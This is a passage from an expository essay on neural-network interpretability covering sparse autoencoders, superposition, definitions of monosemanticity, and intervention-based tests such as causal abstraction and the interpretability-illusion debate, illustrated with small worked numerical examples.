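The loss function can encourage this. Suppose French and money are each either absent or at strength 5, and the autoencoder has room for a third direction, which points the same way as (7, 1). It can then represent a French sentence about money with that direction alone, at a strength of √50, or about 7.1. The reconstruction is still exact, and the loss falls from 10λ to 7.1λ. The learned feature for French is now inactive on French sentences about money, although the layer is unchanged and a later neuron with weights 0.6 and 0.8 still receives an input of 5.

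Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, describe how autoencoders that reconstruct activations accurately from few learned features often fail to make those features monosemantic. A low loss therefore does not guarantee that the learned features are easy to interpret, or that they are the ones the network uses.

Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data learned mostly different features when training started from different random values. Barez and colleagues note that frequent features with clear meanings tend to be more stable, and that broad groups of related features may recur even when the individual features don't.

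Shabalin and Piotrowski report that in a transcoder with about 32,000 learned features, some 9,800 had a close match in a second training run, and 7,600 of these also matched a neuron. With about a million features, only 22,000, or about 2 per cent, had a close match in the second run, and just under half of these matched a neuron. These figures depend on the transcoder's design, and the researchers mention that another type had many recurring features that didn't match neurons.

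They also deliberately varied the transcoder's starting weights. When training began from random weights, 11 per cent of the learned features had incoming weights roughly aligned with a neuron's. When it began from weights close to those of the neurons, 92 per cent did. Both transcoders reached the same loss, so a list made up mostly of neurons can fit the same layer about as well as one made up mostly of other directions.

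Even if activations were sums of a few features from one true list, an autoencoder might not recover that list. Mathematicians have proved that similar methods can recover such a list when its directions overlap little enough, but Barez and colleagues think large overlaps are probably unavoidable in language models. Some researchers have instead retrained the language model so that its activations have a unique description. The retrained model may be easier to study, but it doesn't show which description was right for the original.

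### Is there superposition in large models?

Superposition in large models remains a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it because they can arise in other ways. Long lists of learned features are better evidence, but researchers choose their length, and Barez and colleagues point out that the same methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition.

Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which ruled out superposition. The neurons were still polysemantic, so polysemantic neurons do not by themselves show that a model uses superposition. To see why polysemantic neurons can form in such a model, suppose each input has exactly one of four equally likely features, A, B, C and D, each of which predicts a different next word. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for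 A, the model predicts A's word with certainty and otherwise gives the three remaining words equal probability. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always gives two words equal probability, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the second arrangement.

In that case nothing in the network distinguishes A from B, so it would be misleading to say that the two features share the neuron. The neuron carries one feature, "A or B". Someone who saw only the inputs that activated the neuron could easily mistake this for superposition.

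The learned features for red and for two-word phrases are more promising evidence, because they separate things that no single neuron separated. To establish superposition, researchers would also need to show that the model uses more such features than the layer has neurons.

Another argument for superposition doesn't rely on autoencoders. The neurons in a Transformer's layer add their outputs to the residual stream, a shared list of numbers that typically has far fewer dimensions than the layer has neurons. If most of the neurons carry separate features and later layers use them, the stream carries more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Evidence that neurons are monosemantic could therefore support superposition in the residual stream. The argument isn't conclusive, since many neurons might contribute to the same few features in the stream.

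### What do the neurons realise if two lists fit?

(7, 1) is French plus money on one list and a single feature for French sentences about money on another. On the dimensioned view, which of these features the neurons realise depends partly on the units that receive their activations, as in the three-lamp example. The autoencoder's training does not use those units. Bricken and colleagues treat this as an advantage, because they can then use a learned feature's effects as an independent check.

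If one later neuron responds to French and another to money, the activations realise the two features on the first list. If a third neuron is active only when both features are present, the activations may also realise the combined feature. The two lists conflict only if someone claims that each is complete, or that a learned feature has effects it lacks.

Shabalin and Piotrowski made a partial check by calculating how a layer's output would respond to small changes in its input. The transcoder's response had a similarity of about 0.3 to the layer's, where 1 is a perfect match. The learned features that matched neurons reached about 0.3 by themselves, while all the others together reached only about 0.05. Many of the others therefore seem to help reproduce the layer's output without responding to changes as the layer does, which is a reason to doubt that the neurons realise them.

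Williams and colleagues think feature splitting seems like a failure mainly because researchers assume there is one true decomposition. Biologists study molecules, cells, organs and ecosystems without asking which is the real unit of life. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it helps people understand, predict and change what a network does.

Pluralism is a convincing response to feature splitting. A list with one feature for banks and a list with two can both be right, like maps of a city at different scales. Pluralism is less convincing as a response to differences between training runs. If two surveyors used the same method at the same scale and their maps showed mostly different streets, we would suspect that the maps left out some real streets or included some that don't exist, rather than conclude that both were equally good. Pluralists can accept this, because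 allowing several good decompositions doesn't commit them to accepting every one.

*the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions a different assumption, that a person can understand each item on the list in isolation. The strong form of the hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues describe it, is that directions are the best way to represent every concept, while the weak form is that this is true of only some concepts. Much of the evidence from learned features supports the weak form, but an autoencoder can't easily provide evidence against the strong one, because its training produces a list of directions whether or not they are the right units.

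Some aspects of behaviour may have no corresponding feature. A route planner might nearly always choose motorways because it compares travel times, without representing anything as a motorway. Its preference for motorways would still be a real property, realised by the steps of its calculation, but there would be no motorway feature to find.

### What "monosemantic" means

Part of the disagreement about features comes from different uses of the word "monosemantic". *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, distinguishes five criteria that researchers use. A unit may count as monosemantic if the inputs that activate it form a coherent set, it reliably detects a particular concept, a short description fits its behaviour, it has a single causal role in the network, or it can't be split into smaller components.

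A unit can meet some of these criteria and fail others. One that responds to "bank" in every context has a short description but is a poor detector of financial institutions. A learned feature for words starting with S may activate on a coherent set of inputs and still fail to activate on "short". A unit might also have a single causal role that nobody can put into words.

The paper argues that a unit is monosemantic if and only if it corresponds to a single variable that matters causally in the network's computation, and splitting it further would not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. Coherent examples can be evidence that a unit meets these conditions, and a short description makes the unit easier to understand, but neither is enough to make it monosemantic.

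This proposal fits well with a pluralist view because it makes the level of detail explicit. A unit for banks in general could be monosemantic in an explanation of how a model chooses grammatical endings but polysemantic in an explanation of how it answers questions about loans. The proposal also means that descriptions and ratings of examples, which provide much of the evidence about neurons and learned features, can't show whether a unit is monosemantic.

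### Similar features in different networks

Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models are "in some fundamental sense composed of features" or whether features are just a convenient description. They do think that finding similar features in different models suggests features are more than a peculiarity of one model. Barez and colleagues distinguish two claims about similarity between models. There is a fair amount of support for the weaker claim, that different networks develop similar algorithms. There is less for the stronger claim, that their internal representations also become alike, partly because recent studies have found the usual measures of similarity to be fragile.

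For example, Arora and colleagues asked a version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and traced its answer to 257 neurons. They picked out 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions. These neurons fell into six groups, including one for Texas, one for saying a capital and one for saying "Austin". The groups matched categories that other researchers had found in a different model. The match is impressive, but somewhat less so because they chose the 23 neurons by hand and already knew the earlier result.

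If both models have a feature that stands for Texas, the features are similar in content, as the word "Texas" and a picture of the state's flag are. They are a case of multiple realisation only if the two models also share a higher-level property. If that property is defined by its causal powers, the features must have similar effects, so comparing the inputs that activate them isn't enough.

Even if the effects match, the realisers must still differ in a way that matters. Using neuron 7 in one model and neuron 900 in the other is not enough, because renumbering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, changes nothing the network does. Like rotating the axes in the three-lamp example, it does not create a second realisation. The case would be stronger if a single neuron carried the Texas feature in one model, while in the other many neurons carried it jointly, each applying its own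 non-linear function.

The two Texas results can't establish a difference of this kind between the models' realisers. Arora and colleagues used neurons as their units, and the earlier researchers used learned features, so the apparent difference might come entirely from the methods. To find out, researchers would have to study both models in the same way.

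## Tests by intervention: which units play the feature's causal role

Flat and dimensioned accounts of realisation both define a realised property by its causal powers. Knowing which inputs activate a unit can't establish those powers, so researchers intervene by changing something inside the network and measuring the effect on the output.

### Changing the part and changing the whole

The best-known philosophical test of this kind comes from Carl Craver's book *Explaining the Brain* (2007). Baumgartner and Casini (2025) explain in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that, under this test, a part's activity is relevant to what the whole does if changing the part changes the whole and changing the whole changes the part. Craver also used the test to rule things out. Blood flow in the brain increases when people perform a mental task, but he concluded that the increase isn't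 part of the mechanism because preventing it doesn't stop them performing the task.

In the two-neuron layer, a French sentence about money gives activations of 7 and 1, and the French and money features both have strength 5. Setting the first neuron to 0 lowers the French readout from 5 to 0.8. Replacing the sentence with an English one about money lowers that neuron's activation from 7 to 4, so the neuron passes both halves of the test for French. It also passes the test for money, and setting it to 0 lowers the money readout from 5 to −0.6.

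Craver didn't require a part to serve only one function, so shared neurons don't refute his test, but they do make it less informative. If the output changes when we set the first neuron to 0, we can't tell whether the loss of the French feature or the money feature caused the change. And in a layer of several thousand neurons, most neurons may have at least a tiny weight in the readout of most features, and would then count as relevant to them.

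The result can also depend on what else is active. In the three-lamp layer, setting neuron A to 0 can strengthen the green feature, weaken it or leave it unchanged, depending on the brightness of the red lamp.

Disabling a part can fail to reveal its contribution if a backup takes over, and backups made Clark's test for whether a belief caused an action fail in the same way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites a case in language models where normally inactive components took over when researchers disabled an earlier one.

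### Can anyone intervene on a whole?

Craver wanted the experiments to use what the philosopher James Woodward calls ideal interventions. When an intervention on one thing is ideal, any effect it has on a second thing comes only through the change in the first. To test whether barometers cause storms, we should move the needle by hand. Lowering the air pressure would also move the needle, but it could cause a storm directly.

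No intervention on a whole can meet this standard with respect to its parts. To lower the French feature from 5 to 0 while keeping money at 5, we have to change the neurons' activations from (7, 1) to (4, −3). The feature changes along with the neurons rather than causing them to change. Baumgartner and others concluded that the second half of Craver's test requires an impossible experiment.

Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich responded in 2021 by treating what the whole does as a relation between an input and an output. Their version requires that supplying the input activates the part, that blocking the part alters the output, and that stimulating the part produces the output. The part's activity must also lie in a similar range in all these experiments. Researchers can run all these tests in a network by recording a neuron's activations on French sentences and then giving it those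 values on other sentences.

Baumgartner and Casini object that this makes the part just another cause, a step between input and output. The new test also gives only a sufficient condition for relevance, so it can't show that a part is irrelevant. They argue that the condition may not even be sufficient, since the experiments could succeed in different circumstances from one another. For example, a neuron might respond to French only in long texts, and affect the output only in short ones, where something else activates it. It could then pass every experiment without ever carrying information about French to the output. This is a serious possibility for neurons whose effects depend on which other features are active.

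Their alternative turns the original difficulty into the test. A part is a constituent if it belongs to a smallest set of parts such that nothing can change the whole without changing at least one member of the set. In the three-lamp layer, the position along the red direction is A's activation. Nothing can change that position without changing A, so A is its only constituent. Both neurons are constituents of the position along the green direction, because changing either one alone would change it.

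This agrees with the list of neurons whose activations determine each readout, and it doesn't require an impossible experiment. But it would count a neuron with a weight of 0.001 as a constituent just as much as one with a weight of 0.9. We still have to measure or calculate each neuron's contribution to learn how much it matters.

### Causal abstraction

Machine-learning researchers usually ask instead whether a network works like a particular algorithm. The theory of causal abstraction makes this precise. Roughly, the algorithm is an accurate simplification of the network if corresponding interventions on the two always have corresponding effects. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) explain this with a very small example in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*.

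The algorithm receives two inputs, stores each in a variable, and answers "true" only if both are true. The network represents true as 1 and false as 0, and has two neurons:

first neuron = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

second neuron = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" if the activations add up to more than 1.8. When both inputs are true, the activations are 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88. Every other combination of inputs gives a total below 1.8, so the network always answers correctly.

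To test whether the first neuron plays the role of the algorithm's first variable, we run the algorithm on a base input, (false, true), and copy in the first variable's value from a source input, (true, true). Both variables are now true, so the algorithm outputs "true". In the network, the base input gives activations of −0.34 and 0.94. We replace the first with 0.60, its value on the source input. The total is then 1.54, and the network outputs "false". The outputs differ, so the neuron doesn't play the variable's role.

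A direction plays the feature's causal role. The layer's position along (0.94, 0.34) always equals the first input, and its position along (−0.34, 0.94) equals the second. If we copy the first position from the source and keep the second from the base, the activations become 0.60 and 1.28, and the network outputs "true". The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output, and with these directions it is 100 per cent.

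In larger networks, researchers have to search for the directions. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, trains a rotation of the layer's axes so that the network agrees with the algorithm as often as possible, without changing the network's weights. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as dividing the layer into subspaces at right angles to one another. Each variable gets a subspace of one or more dimensions, and another subspace holds activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

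### Same or different?

In their main experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network to compare two pairs of objects. Each object was a list of four random numbers. The correct output was "true" if the objects matched in both pairs or in neither, as in AABB and ABCD, and "false" otherwise, as in ABCC. The network reached perfect accuracy, even on objects that were not in its training data.

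The obvious algorithm checks whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair does, then compares the two results. To test for it, the researchers took these intermediate results from different source inputs and checked whether the network gave the same answer as the algorithm. Guessing would be right about half the time.

In a version of the network with 16 neurons per layer, rotated subspaces of eight dimensions for each result gave an accuracy of 1.00 in the first layer, and subspaces of one dimension gave 0.88. The best groups of neurons found by direct search reached 0.60, and the groups closest to the learned subspaces reached 0.73. These figures are the best of three training runs, measured on the swaps used to train the rotation. In the third layer, even the rotated subspaces did no better than chance.

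Two further checks support the result. An algorithm that stored the first object, rather than whether the left pair matched, scored about 0.5 in every layer. The researchers also looked for a representation of the first object inside the subspace for the left pair and found none. The network seems to have kept whether the objects matched and discarded their identities.

In a second experiment, the language model BERT had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, as "a man is in a car" follows from "a man is in a taxi". A subspace for the relation between the two changed words scored 1.00. But a second rotation divided it almost perfectly into one representation of each word, so the subspace held two features rather than the single feature "taxi implies car". A perfect score can therefore show that a subspace plays a variable's role without showing that it carries only one feature.

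### The role without the neurons

The relation between a variable and a subspace is much like flat realisation. The algorithm defines the variable by its causes and effects, and the layer's position in the subspace plays this causal role. Both the role and the position belong to the layer. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) similarly treats computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation, in which a computational model identifies the relevant causes.

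The dimensioned account also requires the neurons' activations to give the layer the powers that define the feature. Swapping subspaces doesn't test this directly. The rotation specifies how much weight each neuron has in the subspace, but each swap changes all the neurons together. The score could be 1.00 whether three neurons produced nearly all of the effect or sixteen contributed equally.

This may not matter for some purposes. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that a network's components can be anything that serves a function in it, including distributed representations. Sometimes neurons are useful components anyway. The image model CLIP classified an apple as a phone when it had a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers explained the mistake by finding neurons that responded both to pictures of things and to their written names.

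Causal abstraction in this form also has trouble with superposition. The method requires subspaces at right angles, and a layer can't have more of these than it has dimensions. Suppose we treat the three lamps as three variables anyway. The green lamp alone gives the state (−0.5, 0.866), and the red lamp alone gives (1, 0). If we copy the position along the red direction from the second state into the first, we get (1, 0.866), and the outputs are 1 for red and 0.25 for green. When both lamps are really on, the state is (0.5, 0.866) and both outputs are 0.5. The swap raised the position along the red direction by 1.5, because the green lamp had already lowered it to −0.5. Adding 1 instead would have given the correct state.

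### Side effects

Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations, and setting a neuron or a direction to zero is a form of ablation. The side effects of both are easy to calculate when the readouts are linear. In the layer for French and money, steering by 5 along the French direction raises the French readout by 5 and does not change the money readout. Raising the first neuron by 5 raises the French readout by 3 and the money readout by 4, so the side effect is larger than the intended effect.

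Directions lose some of this advantage in superposition, because steering one feature also changes the readout of every feature that overlaps with it. Summed over many features, these changes could exceed the side effects of changing a single neuron. A fair comparison in a trained model should therefore match the sizes of the intended effects and then measure the side effects.

The equality experiment partly tests for side effects, because a swap of the left result that also disturbed the right one would often make the network give the wrong answer. The difference between 1.00 for rotated subspaces and 0.73 for groups of neurons therefore partly reflects side effects. But the experiment covers only two variables in a small network, and it can't detect disturbances that don't change the answer.

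### A pathway the network doesn't normally use

An intervention can have exactly the expected effect without working the way the network does. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input, three neurons and one output. An input of *x* gives the activations (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second activation plus the third, so it always equals the input. Only the third neuron carries the signal, because the first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

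Now suppose the input is 1, and we take the direction midway between the first two neurons' axes and replace the position along it with the position from a run with an input of 5. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. We would expect this output if the direction carried the input, but the third neuron is still at 1. The output changed because the difference in the first neuron between the two runs caused the swap to switch on the second neuron.

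They found something similar in GPT-2. The model read sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, and it had to supply "Mary". They looked for a direction that carried the order of the names in a layer that earlier work had found made no significant contribution. Swapping activations along a learned direction removed 46.7 per cent of the model's preference for the right name, but replacing all the layer's activations strengthened the preference by 8 per cent. When they removed the part of the direction that the next weights do not pass on, its effect fell to 13.5 per cent.

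A direction in the residual stream did much better, reversing the preference with an effect of 140.7 per cent, which fell only to 127.5 per cent after the same removal. Makelov and colleagues concluded that this direction carried the order of the names, while the first direction had activated a dormant pathway.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, deny that this is an illusion. They point out that in the three-neuron network, even the third neuron, the one everyone agrees carries the signal, fails the test of removing whatever the output weights ignore. Swapping in its whole value from a run with an input of 5 gives an output of 5, but after the removal the output is only 1.8. They also note that the suspicious direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they interpret as a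 failure to find any structure rather than a misleading success.

The first objection is a good argument against the removal test. The three-neuron network is also a poor guide to which direction is real, because no non-linear function fixes its axes. Makelov and colleagues themselves show that after a suitable rotation, the "illusory" direction takes the place of the third neuron. But in GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

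The second objection is weaker. Several components may contribute to one answer, so a swap can have a large effect without changing the answer by itself. The result for the whole layer also doesn't depend on the removal test. If replacing all of the layer's activations doesn't weaken the model's preference, then on these sentences the layer can't be conveying much about the order of the names, unless two parts of it convey the order and cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely in as many layers as their results would require.

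### Parts with larger effects than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that such cancellation makes a part appear to have a larger effect than the whole. If we divide a layer's state into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of swapping each part add up, at least approximately, to the effect of swapping everything. In the three-neuron network, swapping the third neuron raises the output by 4, and so does swapping along the misleading direction. Swapping along the remaining direction, (1, −1, 0), lowers it by 4, so the total is 4, the same as for the whole layer. Swapping along another direction would raise the output by about 8.3, more than twice the effect of swapping all three neurons.

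Methods that optimise for large effects tend to find such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested distributed alignment search at 18,221 places in six small language models. At 16,489 of them, a learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole state. In one film review, replacing the whole state at the verb produced 9 per cent of the effect of changing the input, while replacing only the part along the learned direction produced 86 per cent. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared.

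A large effect wasn't necessarily specific, either. On a benchmark of 29 language tasks, learned directions typically had two to three times the effect of the whole state. The benchmark measures selectivity by subtracting the effect on a control task with arbitrary labels. On this measure, the learned directions typically did no better than the whole state in seven of the nine model sizes.

These dormant powers are real, in that the layer would produce the larger effect if its activations had the values that the swap gives them. But to claim that certain activations realise the French feature in a running network, we need evidence that they play its causal role on ordinary inputs, not just that they could play it. Replacing the whole state is a useful check because it copies only activations that the network itself produced.

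### Matching any network to any algorithm

In 1988 Hilary Putnam raised a more general doubt about mappings by arguing that every ordinary physical object realises every finite automaton, a simple kind of abstract computer. Suppose a rock passes through three slightly different states in three seconds, and an automaton goes from A to B and back to A. If we call the rock's first and third states "A" and its second "B", the rock has gone through the automaton's steps. John Searle similarly suggested that the wall behind him was running a word processor, because some pattern of its molecular movements would have the right structure.

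David Chalmers and others replied that realising a computation takes more than matching a single sequence of states. The object would also have to behave correctly if its inputs or earlier states were different, and nobody has reason to think the rock would. Causal abstraction seems to build in this requirement, because every swap tests what would happen if some value were different.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that swaps alone can't show which algorithm a network implements if the mapping can be any reversible function. Their theorem assumes that the network solves the task, that the possible inputs are countable, and that each layer keeps all the information about the input. It also assumes that each layer has some state that produces each possible output, and that the network has enough neurons in a suitable order to match the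 algorithm's steps. Then, for any algorithm that solves the task, some mapping makes the network agree perfectly with it under all swaps of values that real inputs can produce. Roughly, the mapping can identify which inputs the swapped values came from and select a state that gives the required answer.

Their experiments went further than the theorem. In the task with Mary and John, flexible mappings reached almost perfect agreement even with language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task. Geiger and colleagues had seen a weaker form of this effect with rotations. They couldn't make small random networks match the equality algorithm, but agreement rose when the random layer was far larger than the input.

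One remedy is to allow only linear mappings such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues found that these approached perfect agreement with a language model only after the model had learned the task. But tests that use this restriction assume that features are directions, so they can't provide independent evidence that they are. A better reason for the restriction than convenience is that a neuron in the next layer can compute a position along a direction in one step, but can't use an elaborate mapping that exists only in a researcher's computer. Still, several later layers together may be able to decode something that one weighted sum can't.

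Another remedy is to test the mapping on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible mappings on names that hadn't appeared in training, agreement was low, which suggests that the mappings had partly memorised the training names. A mapping that works on new names is more likely to describe the network, but in other experiments flexible mappings also worked on unseen inputs.

Restrictions may still leave more than one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) explain that a perfect score means every possible intervention has the same effect in the network and the algorithm. According to Sutter and colleagues, the same paper shows that many algorithms can match one network. This is less worrying than the result about arbitrary mappings, because a layer's activations can realise several properties at once, and two algorithms may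 describe the same process in different detail. It becomes a problem if the algorithms imply conflicting claims about what the network computes.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose choosing the shortest explanation that is accurate enough and detailed enough to reconstruct what each component does. Calling every component "a mathematical function" would be correct and short, but not detailed enough. If the components are neurons, an explanation of the French feature would have to include what each neuron contributes to it. A match between an algorithm and a subspace leaves this out.
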